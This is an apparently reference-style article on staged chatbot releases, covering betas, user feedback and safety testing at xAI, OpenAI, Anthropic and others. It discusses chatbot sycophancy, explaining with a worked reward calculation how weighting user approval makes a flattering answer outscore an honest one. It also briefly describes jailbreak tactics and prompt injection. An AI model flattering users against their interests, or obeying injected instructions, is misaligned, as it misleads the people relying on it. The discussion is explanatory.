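# Early-beta chatbot releases to paying subscribers: user feedback, staged access and safety testing

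## What a staged chatbot release is

In December 2023 Elon Musk announced that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, was open to all US subscribers to Premium+, the $16-a-month top tier of his social network X. He warned them of "many issues at first", promised rapid improvement almost every day and said he appreciated their feedback (TechCrunch, 2023).

AI companies often launch chatbots in a staged release, in which the developer makes a model available to successively larger groups and can stop or change it between steps. Grok's first step was also a paid beta, a release with a label such as beta, preview, experimental or early access that is open only to paying subscribers. Musk planned to extend it to all English-speaking subscribers in about a week, and then to Japanese ones. The last stage is general availability, when the developer calls the product finished and offers it without the label.

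Subscribers get the newest model early, which gives the developer revenue and many fault reports. It is harder to find out how much safety testing the developer has done by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, the public and policymakers know little about how companies evaluate and safeguard most of their advanced models.

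### Models, systems and tests

A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is the whole product around it, including tools, filters and settings. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other applications. The difference matters for testing because a model that gives dangerous answers on its own may be fairly safe behind a good filter, and a model that behaved well in a text-only test may do damage once it can browse the web.

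After the main training run, developers alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until it meets their specifications. Each version they save is called a checkpoint, and a test result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of a model's abilities and behaviour before anyone outside the developer and its testers can use it. In a simple test, evaluators give the model a fixed list of forbidden requests and count how often it complies. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it and before releasing it publicly, and GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

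In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully or break its rules, for instance by rewording a request it has refused or splitting the request into steps that look innocent. Both methods still work some of the time.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the developer's published report on these tests and the safeguards that followed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of the system card for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2.

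A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Frameworks typically set if-then rules. For example, if a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer must add certain safeguards before release. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Developers write their own frameworks and can change them. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised its framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

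A missing system card is easy to misread because it has several possible explanations. The developer may not have run safety tests, so nobody knows how safe the product is. It may have run them only after subscribers had access, exposing the first users to an unmeasured risk. Or it may have run them before release without publishing the results, in which case the product may be safe, but outsiders have to trust the developer on that.

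### How a chatbot beta differs from a software beta

Software companies ran betas long before they released chatbots, but much of how those betas work doesn't apply to a chatbot. The testers of a new spreadsheet program, for example, use it for ordinary work and report what breaks. An engineer repeats the same steps, sees the same crash and fixes it. If the program destroys a file, the file usually belongs to someone who agreed to try unfinished software.

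People can type anything into a chatbot, so its developer cannot anticipate or test every use. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot might claim not to know an answer but give it correctly after a slight rephrasing, and that repeating the same prompt could also change the result. A subscriber may therefore report a fault that engineers never reproduce. If millions of people use the chatbot, a fault that does not appear in ten tries can still affect thousands of them.

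A release can harm people who have never used the product. Trolls fed offensive phrases to Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which then posted offensive tweets, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) treats the episode as the standard example of harm by users with little skill. Deepfake apps are worse. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes apps that put a simple interface on top of an image generator, and that people have used to make intimate images of others without their consent, with minors among both the users and the victims. A subscriber can accept a warning about "many issues" for themselves, but not for the people in those images.

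Developers keep fine-tuning a chatbot after launch (training it further on new examples) and connecting it to new sources of information, and they may not tell users that the model has changed. Fine-tuning can have wider effects than an ordinary software update usually does, so a change that makes a chatbot politer might also alter how it handles a medical question. Musk promised that Grok would improve almost every day, which meant that what subscribers learned about it in its first week might not be true of the version other people got in the second.

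### From GPT-2 to the research preview

The best-known early staged release of a language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs but was not a chatbot. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. The first version, published in February, had 124 million parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

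OpenAI used the time for research, which Solaiman and colleagues set out in their 2019 report. Four outside institutions got early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model, the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its text, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. OpenAI's own staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a handful of explicit plans, but no direct misuse. They acknowledged that such monitoring mostly catches amateurs, since states and sophisticated criminal groups are much harder to observe. Students elsewhere had rebuilt GPT-2, and one group had published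 its version, which left less reason to hold the original back.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey, later described the small first release as a way to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also proposed that a neutral board, independent of the developer, choose who gets early access, but no paid beta follows this proposal.

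GPT-2's staged release was an imperfect precedent for the paid beta. Each public stage gave everyone a larger model, whereas each stage of a chatbot beta gives roughly the same model to more people. OpenAI also could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. The company came closer to the modern pattern in June 2020, when it began offering GPT-3 in a private beta through an API, a connection that lets outside programs use a model on the developer's servers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) recounts that OpenAI kept a waitlist until it felt more confident that it could detect misuse, including kinds it had not expected to matter much, such as spam for dubious medical products.

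OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 without first limiting it to a small group of users. It called the chatbot a "research preview" and made it free. It acknowledged that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and it ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. In the launch post, OpenAI described this approach as part of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models step by step to learn from real use. By April 2023, it was offering GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers and hoped to extend it to more people over time.

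Solaiman arranged model releases from 2018 to 2022 along a gradient with six levels. By then developers were releasing models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" were no longer very useful descriptions.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Versions or parts of the system, one after another | GPT-2 |
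| Hosted | Use through a website or app | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model's files | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The files, the training data and the documentation | BLOOM |

The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outside researchers can examine the system and the less control the developer has over misuse. A paid chatbot beta combines the hosted and staged levels. Solaiman treats whether to gate access at all as a separate choice. A gate restricts access selectively to keep out risky uses. A subscription fee is a weak gate because it lets in anyone who pays.

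A developer that hosts a model can still withdraw it. Meta took down the demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights (the model's learned numbers), but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

Stages have no standard length, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Musk allowed about a week between Grok's release to American subscribers and its release to other English-speaking subscribers. A week is probably long enough to catch crashes and embarrassing answers, but little else.

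### OpenAI's argument and Brundage's objection

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025, explains why the company releases systems in steps. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any task a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, today's models are useful mainly as practice for AGI, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to require. The post cites GPT-2 as an example of this earlier thinking. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

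Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview for Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He said some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a great deal from the old ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in its post, which describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. The argument for iterative deployment is stronger within a single staged release, where the model everyone gets next month should be much like the one subscribers have today, provided the developer hasn't changed it too much in between.

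Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI for several years, objected to the part about GPT-2. He was the second author of the 2019 report, so he was defending his own work. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which is what the company now calls iterative deployment, and that none of the caution was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* quotes him as saying that a full release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but that this didn't make it responsible given the information available in 2019.

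The 2019 report supports his account of the history. It lists fake news, impersonation and spam as its worries, all of them near-term, and describes a plan to use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. Critics at the time called the danger exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The lack of visible misuse is consistent with their view but doesn't prove it, because the public didn't have the largest model for most of those nine months.

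Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof, fearing that OpenAI was preparing to dismiss concerns as alarmist and keep shipping products unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, expressed a similar view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. He thinks developers can be bolder when the model stays on their servers, as in a chatbot beta, because they can still turn it off.

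The argument for learning from use doesn't show that a developer can test less before release, and OpenAI's own statements don't treat either as a substitute for the other. In its 2022 post on misuse, OpenAI listed risk analysis before deployment first among its methods and a small initial user base second. A year later, it said that it tests rigorously before any new release and also learns from real use, partly because laboratory testing has limits. The 2025 post also commits the company to assessments before and after deployment.

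Less testing before release is reasonable for problems such as a chatbot's tone or factual slips, but not for the worst harms. The case for less testing is that pre-release tests are an unreliable guide to real-world risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap, and that longer testing delays what the developer can learn from users. But in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A developer can't responsibly leave it to paying subscribers to find out whether a model gives that kind of help.

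## How access widens from paying subscribers to everyone

A chatbot release can have up to seven steps. The developer's staff use the model first, then invited testers, then subscribers to the most expensive plan, then subscribers to cheaper plans, then free users. Outside programmers get it through the API, and the developer finally declares general availability. Few releases include every step, and developers often combine or reorder them.

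The plan names are confusing. At OpenAI, Pro is the top plan for individuals and costs $100 to $500 a month, while Plus and Go are cheaper. At Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, Pro is the cheaper paid plan and Max is the top one. xAI sells Grok through X, where the top plan is Premium+, and separately as SuperGrok ($30 a month) or SuperGrok Heavy ($300 a month).

### Staff and invited testers

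On 28 June 2026, Musk announced that Grok 4.5 was in private beta at his companies Tesla and SpaceX (which has merged with xAI). IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quotes him as saying that it came close to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models, in early tests. At this stage, a company can replace or drop the model without telling customers.

A staff beta is limited by who tests the product. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) links the public release to positive feedback from the beta, but that feedback came from companies that Musk runs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, only ten days after the private beta became known. Staff also tend to try a product on office work. Anthropic employees used early versions of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, to manage calendars, schedule meetings and draft emails.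 This was useful practice, but it covered only a narrow range of what people do in a browser.

Invited testers are the first people outside the company to get access. In November 2023, xAI offered the original Grok prototype to a limited number of people in the United States and opened a waitlist for others. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) calls it a very early beta and the best the company could do with two months of training. Musk planned to give it to all Premium+ subscribers once it was out of early beta, according to ANI's *Musk says X premium subscribers to get early access to chatbot Grok*. Premium+ subscribers in the United States got access that December.

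Anthropic was more careful with Claude for Chrome, which can click links and fill in forms on a user's behalf. PPC Land reported that the company launched it on 26 August 2025 for only 1,000 subscribers to Max, which then cost $100 to $200 a month, with a waitlist for everyone else. The pilot combined two steps, since every tester was both invited and a top-tier customer. Anthropic could switch the extension off for 1,000 people fairly easily, but it could not take back an email that Claude had already sent for one of them.

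According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the first outside users of GPT-6 Astra were a limited set of organisations, which got access on 3 September 2026, with wider access planned within days. Extra monitoring could pause or stop a conversation if an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) seemed to have misread its instructions. By 9 September, ChatGPT's voice feature could also use Astra, depending on the user's plan.

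Even when subscribers are the first to get the finished product, members of the public have sometimes used the model before them, without knowing which model it was. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one, xAI entered an early version of Grok-2 as "sus-column-r" (xAI, *Grok-2 Beta Release*, 2024). It did the same with Grok 3 under the name "chocolate". The votes gave xAI a ranking to advertise at launch.

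### The most expensive plan

When Grok 4.3 appeared in the menu on Grok's website on 17 April 2026, only SuperGrok Heavy subscribers, who paid $300 a month, could use it. Doolpa's *xAI Ships Grok 4.3 Beta Quietly* (2026) reports that the company published no press release, blog post or model card and gave no date for access on cheaper plans. Doolpa and Build Fast with AI both report that people on the $30 plan could see the model in the menu but couldn't select it. Both are small technology sites, so the finer details may be unreliable. BASENOR's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* reports that Musk confirmed the early beta, with improvements almost every day and release notes to follow.

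xAI's near-daily changes show how much a developer can still reverse at this stage. Because xAI hosts the model, it could replace Monday's version on Tuesday and restore Monday's on Wednesday, even if some paying customers objected.

Damage a feature has already done is much harder to reverse. After xAI opened a beta of Grok Build, its coding tool, in May 2026, users discovered that running it in a folder could upload the folder's entire contents to xAI's cloud storage. Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, cites one person who ran it in their home directory and watched it upload their password database and SSH keys, the files that let them log in to other computers. xAI disabled uploading, and Musk promised to delete the data. Anyone whose keys had been uploaded would still have been wise to replace them.

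Anthropic limited Cowork to its top plan for four days before widening access. Cowork lets Claude read, edit and create files in a folder on the user's computer. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that it launched on 12 January 2026 for Max subscribers with Apple computers. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) warns that Claude can delete local files if told to, and might misinterpret an instruction. Anthropic extended Cowork to Pro subscribers on 16 January, to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February, keeping the label "research preview" throughout.

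OpenAI's dots are agents that keep working between conversations and have their own computer in the cloud. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI began gradually rolling them out to eligible adults on Business Premium and Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Enterprise customers got dots as a beta that was off by default. On 28 October, OpenAI added a beta that let Pro users in the United States exchange text messages with their dot.

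Access can also differ within a top plan. On the same day as dots, OpenAI introduced a $500 version of Pro, the only one with Astra Ultrafast, which runs the same GPT-6 Astra model faster. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 versions can't unlock it by buying extra credits.

### Cheaper plans and free users

The next subscribers usually get access quickly, but with tighter limits. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and fill in forms, on 17 July 2025. It promised access to Pro users by the end of that day and to Plus and Team users over the next few days. Pro users got 400 messages a month and the others 40 (MacRumors, 2025). Access for Enterprise and Edu, the plan for schools and universities, began on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland waited longer. The Decoder reported at launch that OpenAI was still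 preparing access there.

Message caps let a developer admit more users with a smaller increase in computing load. They also limit how much harm a single user can do in a month, though developers rarely describe them that way. A developer can lower a cap overnight, so raising one is among the easiest decisions to reverse.

xAI moved faster with Grok 3. On 18 February 2025, according to Stuff (2025), Musk announced the beta for Premium+ members only. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), dated a day later, already includes subscribers to the cheaper Premium plan and describes a rollout to all Grok users with usage limits. Premium+ subscribers kept higher limits and immediate access to two extra features, Think (for longer reasoning) and DeepSearch (an agent that researches a question online). Yet the models were "still in training", in xAI's words, and it expected them to change rapidly with feedback.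 Free users were therefore about to get a model that its developer hadn't finished.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT's main chat window to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users on 7 October 2026, and planned to start on Free and Go the next day. But the first group got a version called GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. In July, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), OpenAI had similarly given most paid plans GPT-5.6 Sol and given Free and Go GPT-5.6 Terra.

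This matters for safety because a staged release no longer means that more and more people get the same model. If subscribers spend weeks finding faults in Sol, their reports may help OpenAI with Luna, but they aren't a test of Luna. Free users who get a different model are in some ways its first public testers, even if they get access after subscribers do.

The order can also depend on the device. In July 2026, OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer office tasks. On the web and phones, Pro, Enterprise and Edu got it first, with Plus and Business due a few days later. The desktop app offered it on every plan, so free users could use Work on a laptop before Plus subscribers could use it on a phone.

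Once free users have a feature, withdrawing it takes planning. On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. It promised a way to move them to a newer format and let people keep using them until a retirement date. This approach is reasonable but much slower than switching off a pilot. A developer could still disable a dangerous feature at once, though doing so would upset far more people than ending a pilot would.

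### The API and general availability

Models used to reach the API later than the chatbot. xAI promised Grok-2 to outside programmers by the end of August 2024, but its *Release Notes* date the public beta of its API to 4 November and the first API model with Grok-2 in its name to 14 December. Grok 3 reached the API on 3 April 2025, about six weeks after its subscriber beta. Since then the gap has often disappeared. Grok 4 was available on the API and on Grok's website on the same day in July 2025, and Grok 4.5 reached the API on the day of its public launch, although users in the European Union waited nine more days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and the API together.

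Unusually, xAI's API notes have no entry for Grok 4.3. They list Grok 4.20 in March 2026 and then Grok 4.5 in July, although Heavy subscribers tested Grok 4.3 in between.

Through the API, a programmer can build the model into a homework app or a shop's help desk, whose customers may never see the warnings from the model's developer or know which model is answering. If a customer misuses the model, the developer may only be able to identify the programmer's account. In September 2026 xAI introduced an optional identifier that lets it trace a rule violation to an individual user of the app instead of the whole account. A month later it let programmers set their own guidelines for how Grok handles sexual content, violence and profanity, so the model may behave differently in an app than it did for subscribers during a beta.

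Other companies' products now depend on the model, and withdrawing it can break them. xAI gave two months' notice before retiring an image model in November 2026, then redirected requests to a newer one. In October, it automatically moved programmers who had chosen the "latest" version of its voice model to Grok Voice 3.0.

When companies call a model generally available, they don't mean that everyone has access to it. When xAI declared Grok 3 generally available in April 2025, it was referring to the API. OpenAI's *Versioonimärkmed*, the Estonian edition of its release notes, marks GPT-6.1 Terra as "GA" (general availability) on 26 October 2026, when the model was going only to paid ChatGPT plans and the API, so free users still had no access.

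Google's labels are closer to a sequence, from experimental to preview to general availability. Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025. In the Gemini app, only subscribers to the $20-a-month Advanced plan could use it at first, while anyone could try it free on Google's site for programmers. Free users of the app got it within a week, and it became generally available in June.

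The releases differ most in how long each group had to wait for the one after it.

| Release | Label at launch | First users outside the company | Who came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, November 2023 | Early beta | A limited number of US users | US Premium+ subscribers ($16) a month later |
| Grok-2, August 2024 | Beta | X Premium and Premium+ | API public beta in November |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | Beta | X Premium+ | Premium within about a day, then free users; API after six weeks |
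| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Experimental | Gemini Advanced ($20) and programmers | Free app users within a week |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None | Pro | Plus and Team within days; Enterprise and Edu after three weeks |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Research preview | 1,000 Max subscribers ($100–200) | Gradual expansion, with no date set |
| Cowork, January 2026 | Research preview | Max on Apple computers | Pro after four days |
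| Grok 4.3, April 2026 | Early access | SuperGrok Heavy ($300) | No date announced |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | None, after a private staff beta | The public and the API | EU users of the API after nine days |
| Dots, September 2026 | None for Pro, beta for Enterprise | Pro (from $100), Business Premium and Enterprise | UK and European Pro users, with no date set |
| GPT-6 in chat, October 2026 | None | All main paid plans | Free and Go after one day, with a different model |

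### Why subscribers go first

Most of the reasons for giving paying subscribers access first have little to do with safety. The simplest is that computing power is scarce. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to Pro users in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had wanted to include Plus from the start but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models. A developer short of chips has to ration access, and charging for it is an obvious way to do so. OpenAI also rationed ChatGPT's voice feature by price in September 2026, allowing three hours a day on Plus, 15 on the $100 version of Pro and unlimited use on the $200 version.

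Early access also gives people a reason to pay a higher subscription price. Engadget's *xAI launches Grok 3 AI, claiming it is capable of 'human reasoning'* reports that X had raised the price of Premium+ from $16 to $22 a month in December 2024, and that it was $40 by the time Grok 3 arrived less than two months later. Showing Grok 4.3 in the menu to subscribers who couldn't use it also advertised, fairly directly, a plan that cost ten times as much.

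Publicity can push a company to widen access as well as to restrict it. PYMNTS cites data from the firm Apptopia showing that the Grok app's average daily users fell 28% between April and July 2026. A company that is losing users has a motive to release its new model to the public soon, even if testers are still finding problems.

Subscribers are also likely to be engaged users. Somebody who pays $100 a month probably uses a chatbot for hours and notices when it gets worse. Anthropic said it released Cowork early to learn what people would use it for and how they thought it could be better, and it encouraged them to try things they didn't expect to work. In 2023 xAI asked its first users for feedback to improve Grok's "capabilities" before a wider release. Neither reason is mainly about safety, although Anthropic also said it would look for ways to make Cowork safer.

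At the Grok 3 launch, Musk called the product "kind of a beta" and told people to expect imperfections, according to BusinessGhana. In its written announcement, xAI mentioned the risk management framework it had published the week before and its interest in making models harder to manipulate, but it didn't link either to its decision to start with subscribers.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for starting small with Claude for Chrome. It was worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. "Internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse", the company said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). It wanted to learn about more kinds of attack before widening access, and it promised to expand only as its safeguards improved. Anthropic's later post, *The Claude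 in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, says that since the pilot the company has added a separate check that compares consequential actions, such as sending a message, with what the user originally asked for. Anthropic doesn't say that the pilot led to the check, but its safeguards did change between the small release and the larger one, as they should when access is staged for safety.

Releasing an agent to a small group first gives the developer time to fix a fault before many people suffer from it, although it doesn't make any single mistake less harmful. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks and each user gives it ten tasks a day, a thousand users would run into about one such mistake every ten days, while a million users would run into 100 a day.

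This argument works for Anthropic's 1,000 users because Anthropic chose the number. It is weaker when a release goes to everyone on a subscription plan. Anyone can join the plan, so a popular launch makes the test group bigger just when the developer knows least about the product. The price keeps the number down, but a company that wanted a small group for safety could set a limit, as Anthropic did.

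The time between steps is another clue to the real reason for staging a release. OpenAI could not have learned much about the safety of GPT-6 from paying users in one day, so the delay was probably meant to spread the load on its servers and catch crashes. Cowork was limited to Max subscribers for four days, which is not much more time to learn about safety. The Claude for Chrome pilot had no fixed end date, and its length depended, at least officially, on progress with safeguards.

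Dots are harder to classify. OpenAI limited them to adults and left them off by default for Enterprise, apparently out of caution. It may have delayed their release in Europe for legal reasons, though its release notes don't give a reason. But it also let the first users run dots for a month without using up their allowance, which suggests it wanted people to use them heavily from the start.

### Preview, beta and early access

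The labels "research preview" and "beta" don't show who has access to a product, what they pay or how many of them there are. OpenAI's first version of ChatGPT was a research preview that anyone could use for free. Anthropic's Cowork was also a research preview, but at first only people who paid at least $100 a month could use it, and it kept the label after Anthropic extended it to every paid plan. The Grok 4.3 beta cost $300 a month.

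A single company's labels can also be inconsistent. xAI's announcement of Grok 3 has "Beta" in its title and "early preview" in its first sentence. Musk called Grok 4.3 an early beta, while the menu label was "Early Access". OpenAI launched Dots for Enterprise customers and Pro users on the same day, and both got the same kind of agent, but only the Enterprise version was labeled a beta. That label seems to reflect what large customers expect from a contract more than how well the agent works.

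Users may get a beta feature without seeking it out. In October 2026 OpenAI released a beta feature in Codex, its coding tool, that predicts the user's next message. It was on by default for adult Pro subscribers unless they turned it off.

The absence of a beta label is no more informative. MacRumors reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for ChatGPT's chat window began rolling out on 23 November 2026 to paid plans including Plus and Pro. A subscriber who uses a newly released model with no label may face as much uncertainty as one who joins a beta. More useful signs of how cautious a release is are how many people have access, what the model can do on their behalf and what the developer must find out before it lets in the next group.

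## How user feedback is collected and used to change the model

Suppose a subscriber asks a newly released chatbot to check her plan for a bookshop. Her figures show a profit of $3,000 a month before rent, and the rent is $4,000. The chatbot calls the plan bold and inspiring and doesn't mention the loss. When a friend points it out, she goes back and presses thumbs-down. Her feedback may change the model, but how depends on what the developer collects and how it uses that information.

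### What each channel records

When a user gives a reply a thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may use it for research or training, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. The stored conversation would include the subscriber's figures and the flattering reply, but not her reason for objecting unless she typed it in. xAI (2025) invites Grok users to submit a reason with their rating, and a limited number of its staff may read conversations to improve the model.

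Very few users rate chatbot responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot get a Love Reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding the message. These hearts are concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. Ratings also depend on when users give them. The bookshop owner would probably have pressed thumbs-up if she had rated the answer straight away.

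Written reports are rarer still, I would guess, for most products, but they can reach the top of a company.

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The emails apparently weren't complaints, and it took a human reader to see that something might be wrong.

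In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new version while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the total ratings without anyone having to read the conversations. Because ratings are rare, this comparison needs a lot of traffic. Meta gave each of three versions at least a million prompts, and at a rate of 0.1% the existing version would have received only about 1,000 hearts. The second version received 9.7% more, with a margin of error from under 1% to almost 19%.

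Retention figures show whether people come back, and they include users who never press a feedback button. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT. But people don't necessarily benefit from a product they return to. When OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may use chatbots more.

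Software can sort far more conversations than staff can read, but only into categories someone has thought of. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

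Social media posts are the fastest feedback to reach a company and the least representative of its users, but they can reveal things that ratings miss. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. These users may never press thumbs-down, in which case the ratings would come from people who mind flattery less.

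### Which conversations companies train on

A subscriber's chats may become training data even if she never rates one, unless she opts out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists data sharing as on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It is off by default for business customers.

| Product and plan | Does the company train on chats? | What a thumbs rating changes |
|---|---|---|
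| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and the API | Not by default | API customers can choose to share a conversation as feedback |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user's setting allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it |
| Claude for Work and the API | Not by default | Anthropic may train on the chats a customer reports |
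| Grok app and website | Yes, unless the user opts out | xAI may train on the feedback, even after an opt-out |
| Grok on X | Yes, along with public posts, unless the user opts out | X and xAI may train on the conversation, even after an opt-out |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and X's help page both state the exception for ratings, but it is easy to overlook. A user who opts out of training for privacy and later rates a bad answer may allow that conversation to be used for training.

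Anthropic describes its setting for training on consumer chats as a choice. The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* described it more critically when the company introduced it in 2025. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. It warns that switching the setting off doesn't remove old chats from models it has already trained or from training that has already started. In some regions outside the EU and UK, people who use xAI's Grok without logging in can't opt out.

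Training data can also come from another product. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model had extra training on anonymised data from Cursor, a coding tool.

### From a complaint to a repair

The quickest fix is to edit the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model gets before every conversation. An engineer could add a line telling the chatbot to check the figures before praising a plan, and every user could have the change that night. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

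A filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. xAI uses filters against child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons on some of the products that offer Grok 4.6. A filter would not help the bookshop owner, since neither her question nor the answer contained anything forbidden.

The developer can turn a subscriber's complaint into a test. If the chatbot overlooked a loss in her business plan, for example, the developer can write 50 plans with a hidden loss in each and count how often the chatbot mentions it. The test shows whether the next version is better, although it doesn't fix the problem. The developer can keep using it on later versions, even after the original complaint is forgotten.

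Further training is the slowest repair and changes the model the most. The developer can write good answers for the model to imitate or reward the model for answers that score well. Training has side effects, so the developer ought to repeat its other tests afterwards. Frequent updates, such as the weekly improvements xAI promised for Grok 4.20, leave little time for retesting.

### How ratings become a reward

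Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Users can't score every answer the model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what they would press. Meta did it in three steps:

1. It collected a million of its chatbot's replies, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label showing whether the user had added a heart. Replies with hearts made up 10% of the set, a hundred times their usual share, so that the reward model had enough examples to learn from.
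2. It trained a small language model on this set to estimate the probability that a new reply would get a heart.
3. A larger chat model wrote four answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it towards the highest-scoring one. It repeated this for about 10,000 steps, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The balance between the rewards matters a great deal. Take two answers to the bookshop question, with invented scores. The honest answer points out the loss of $1,000 a month. It gets 0.9 for quality, but the reward model predicts only a 0.4 chance of a thumbs-up. The flattering answer includes a few useful tips about suppliers, so it gets 0.6 for quality, and its predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user approval, then

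total score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

The honest answer scores higher when *w* is 0.2 (0.80 to 0.66), but the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (0.75 to 0.65). The order flips when *w* passes 0.375. A developer can therefore reward flattery without deciding that it is good, simply by putting too much weight on a signal that is often useful.

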